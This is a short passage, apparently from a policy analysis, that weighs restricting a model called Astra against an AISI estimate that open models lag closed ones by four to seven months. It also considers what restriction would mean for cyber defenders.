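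This matters for the decision about Astra because Astra's main danger is its ability to attack well-protected software. If a downloadable model matched Astra four to seven months after Astra's release, it would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026, so the delay could be longer. Restricting Astra can still give defenders several months to find and fix flaws. Defenders without access to its advanced functions would have the same amount of time but weaker tools.
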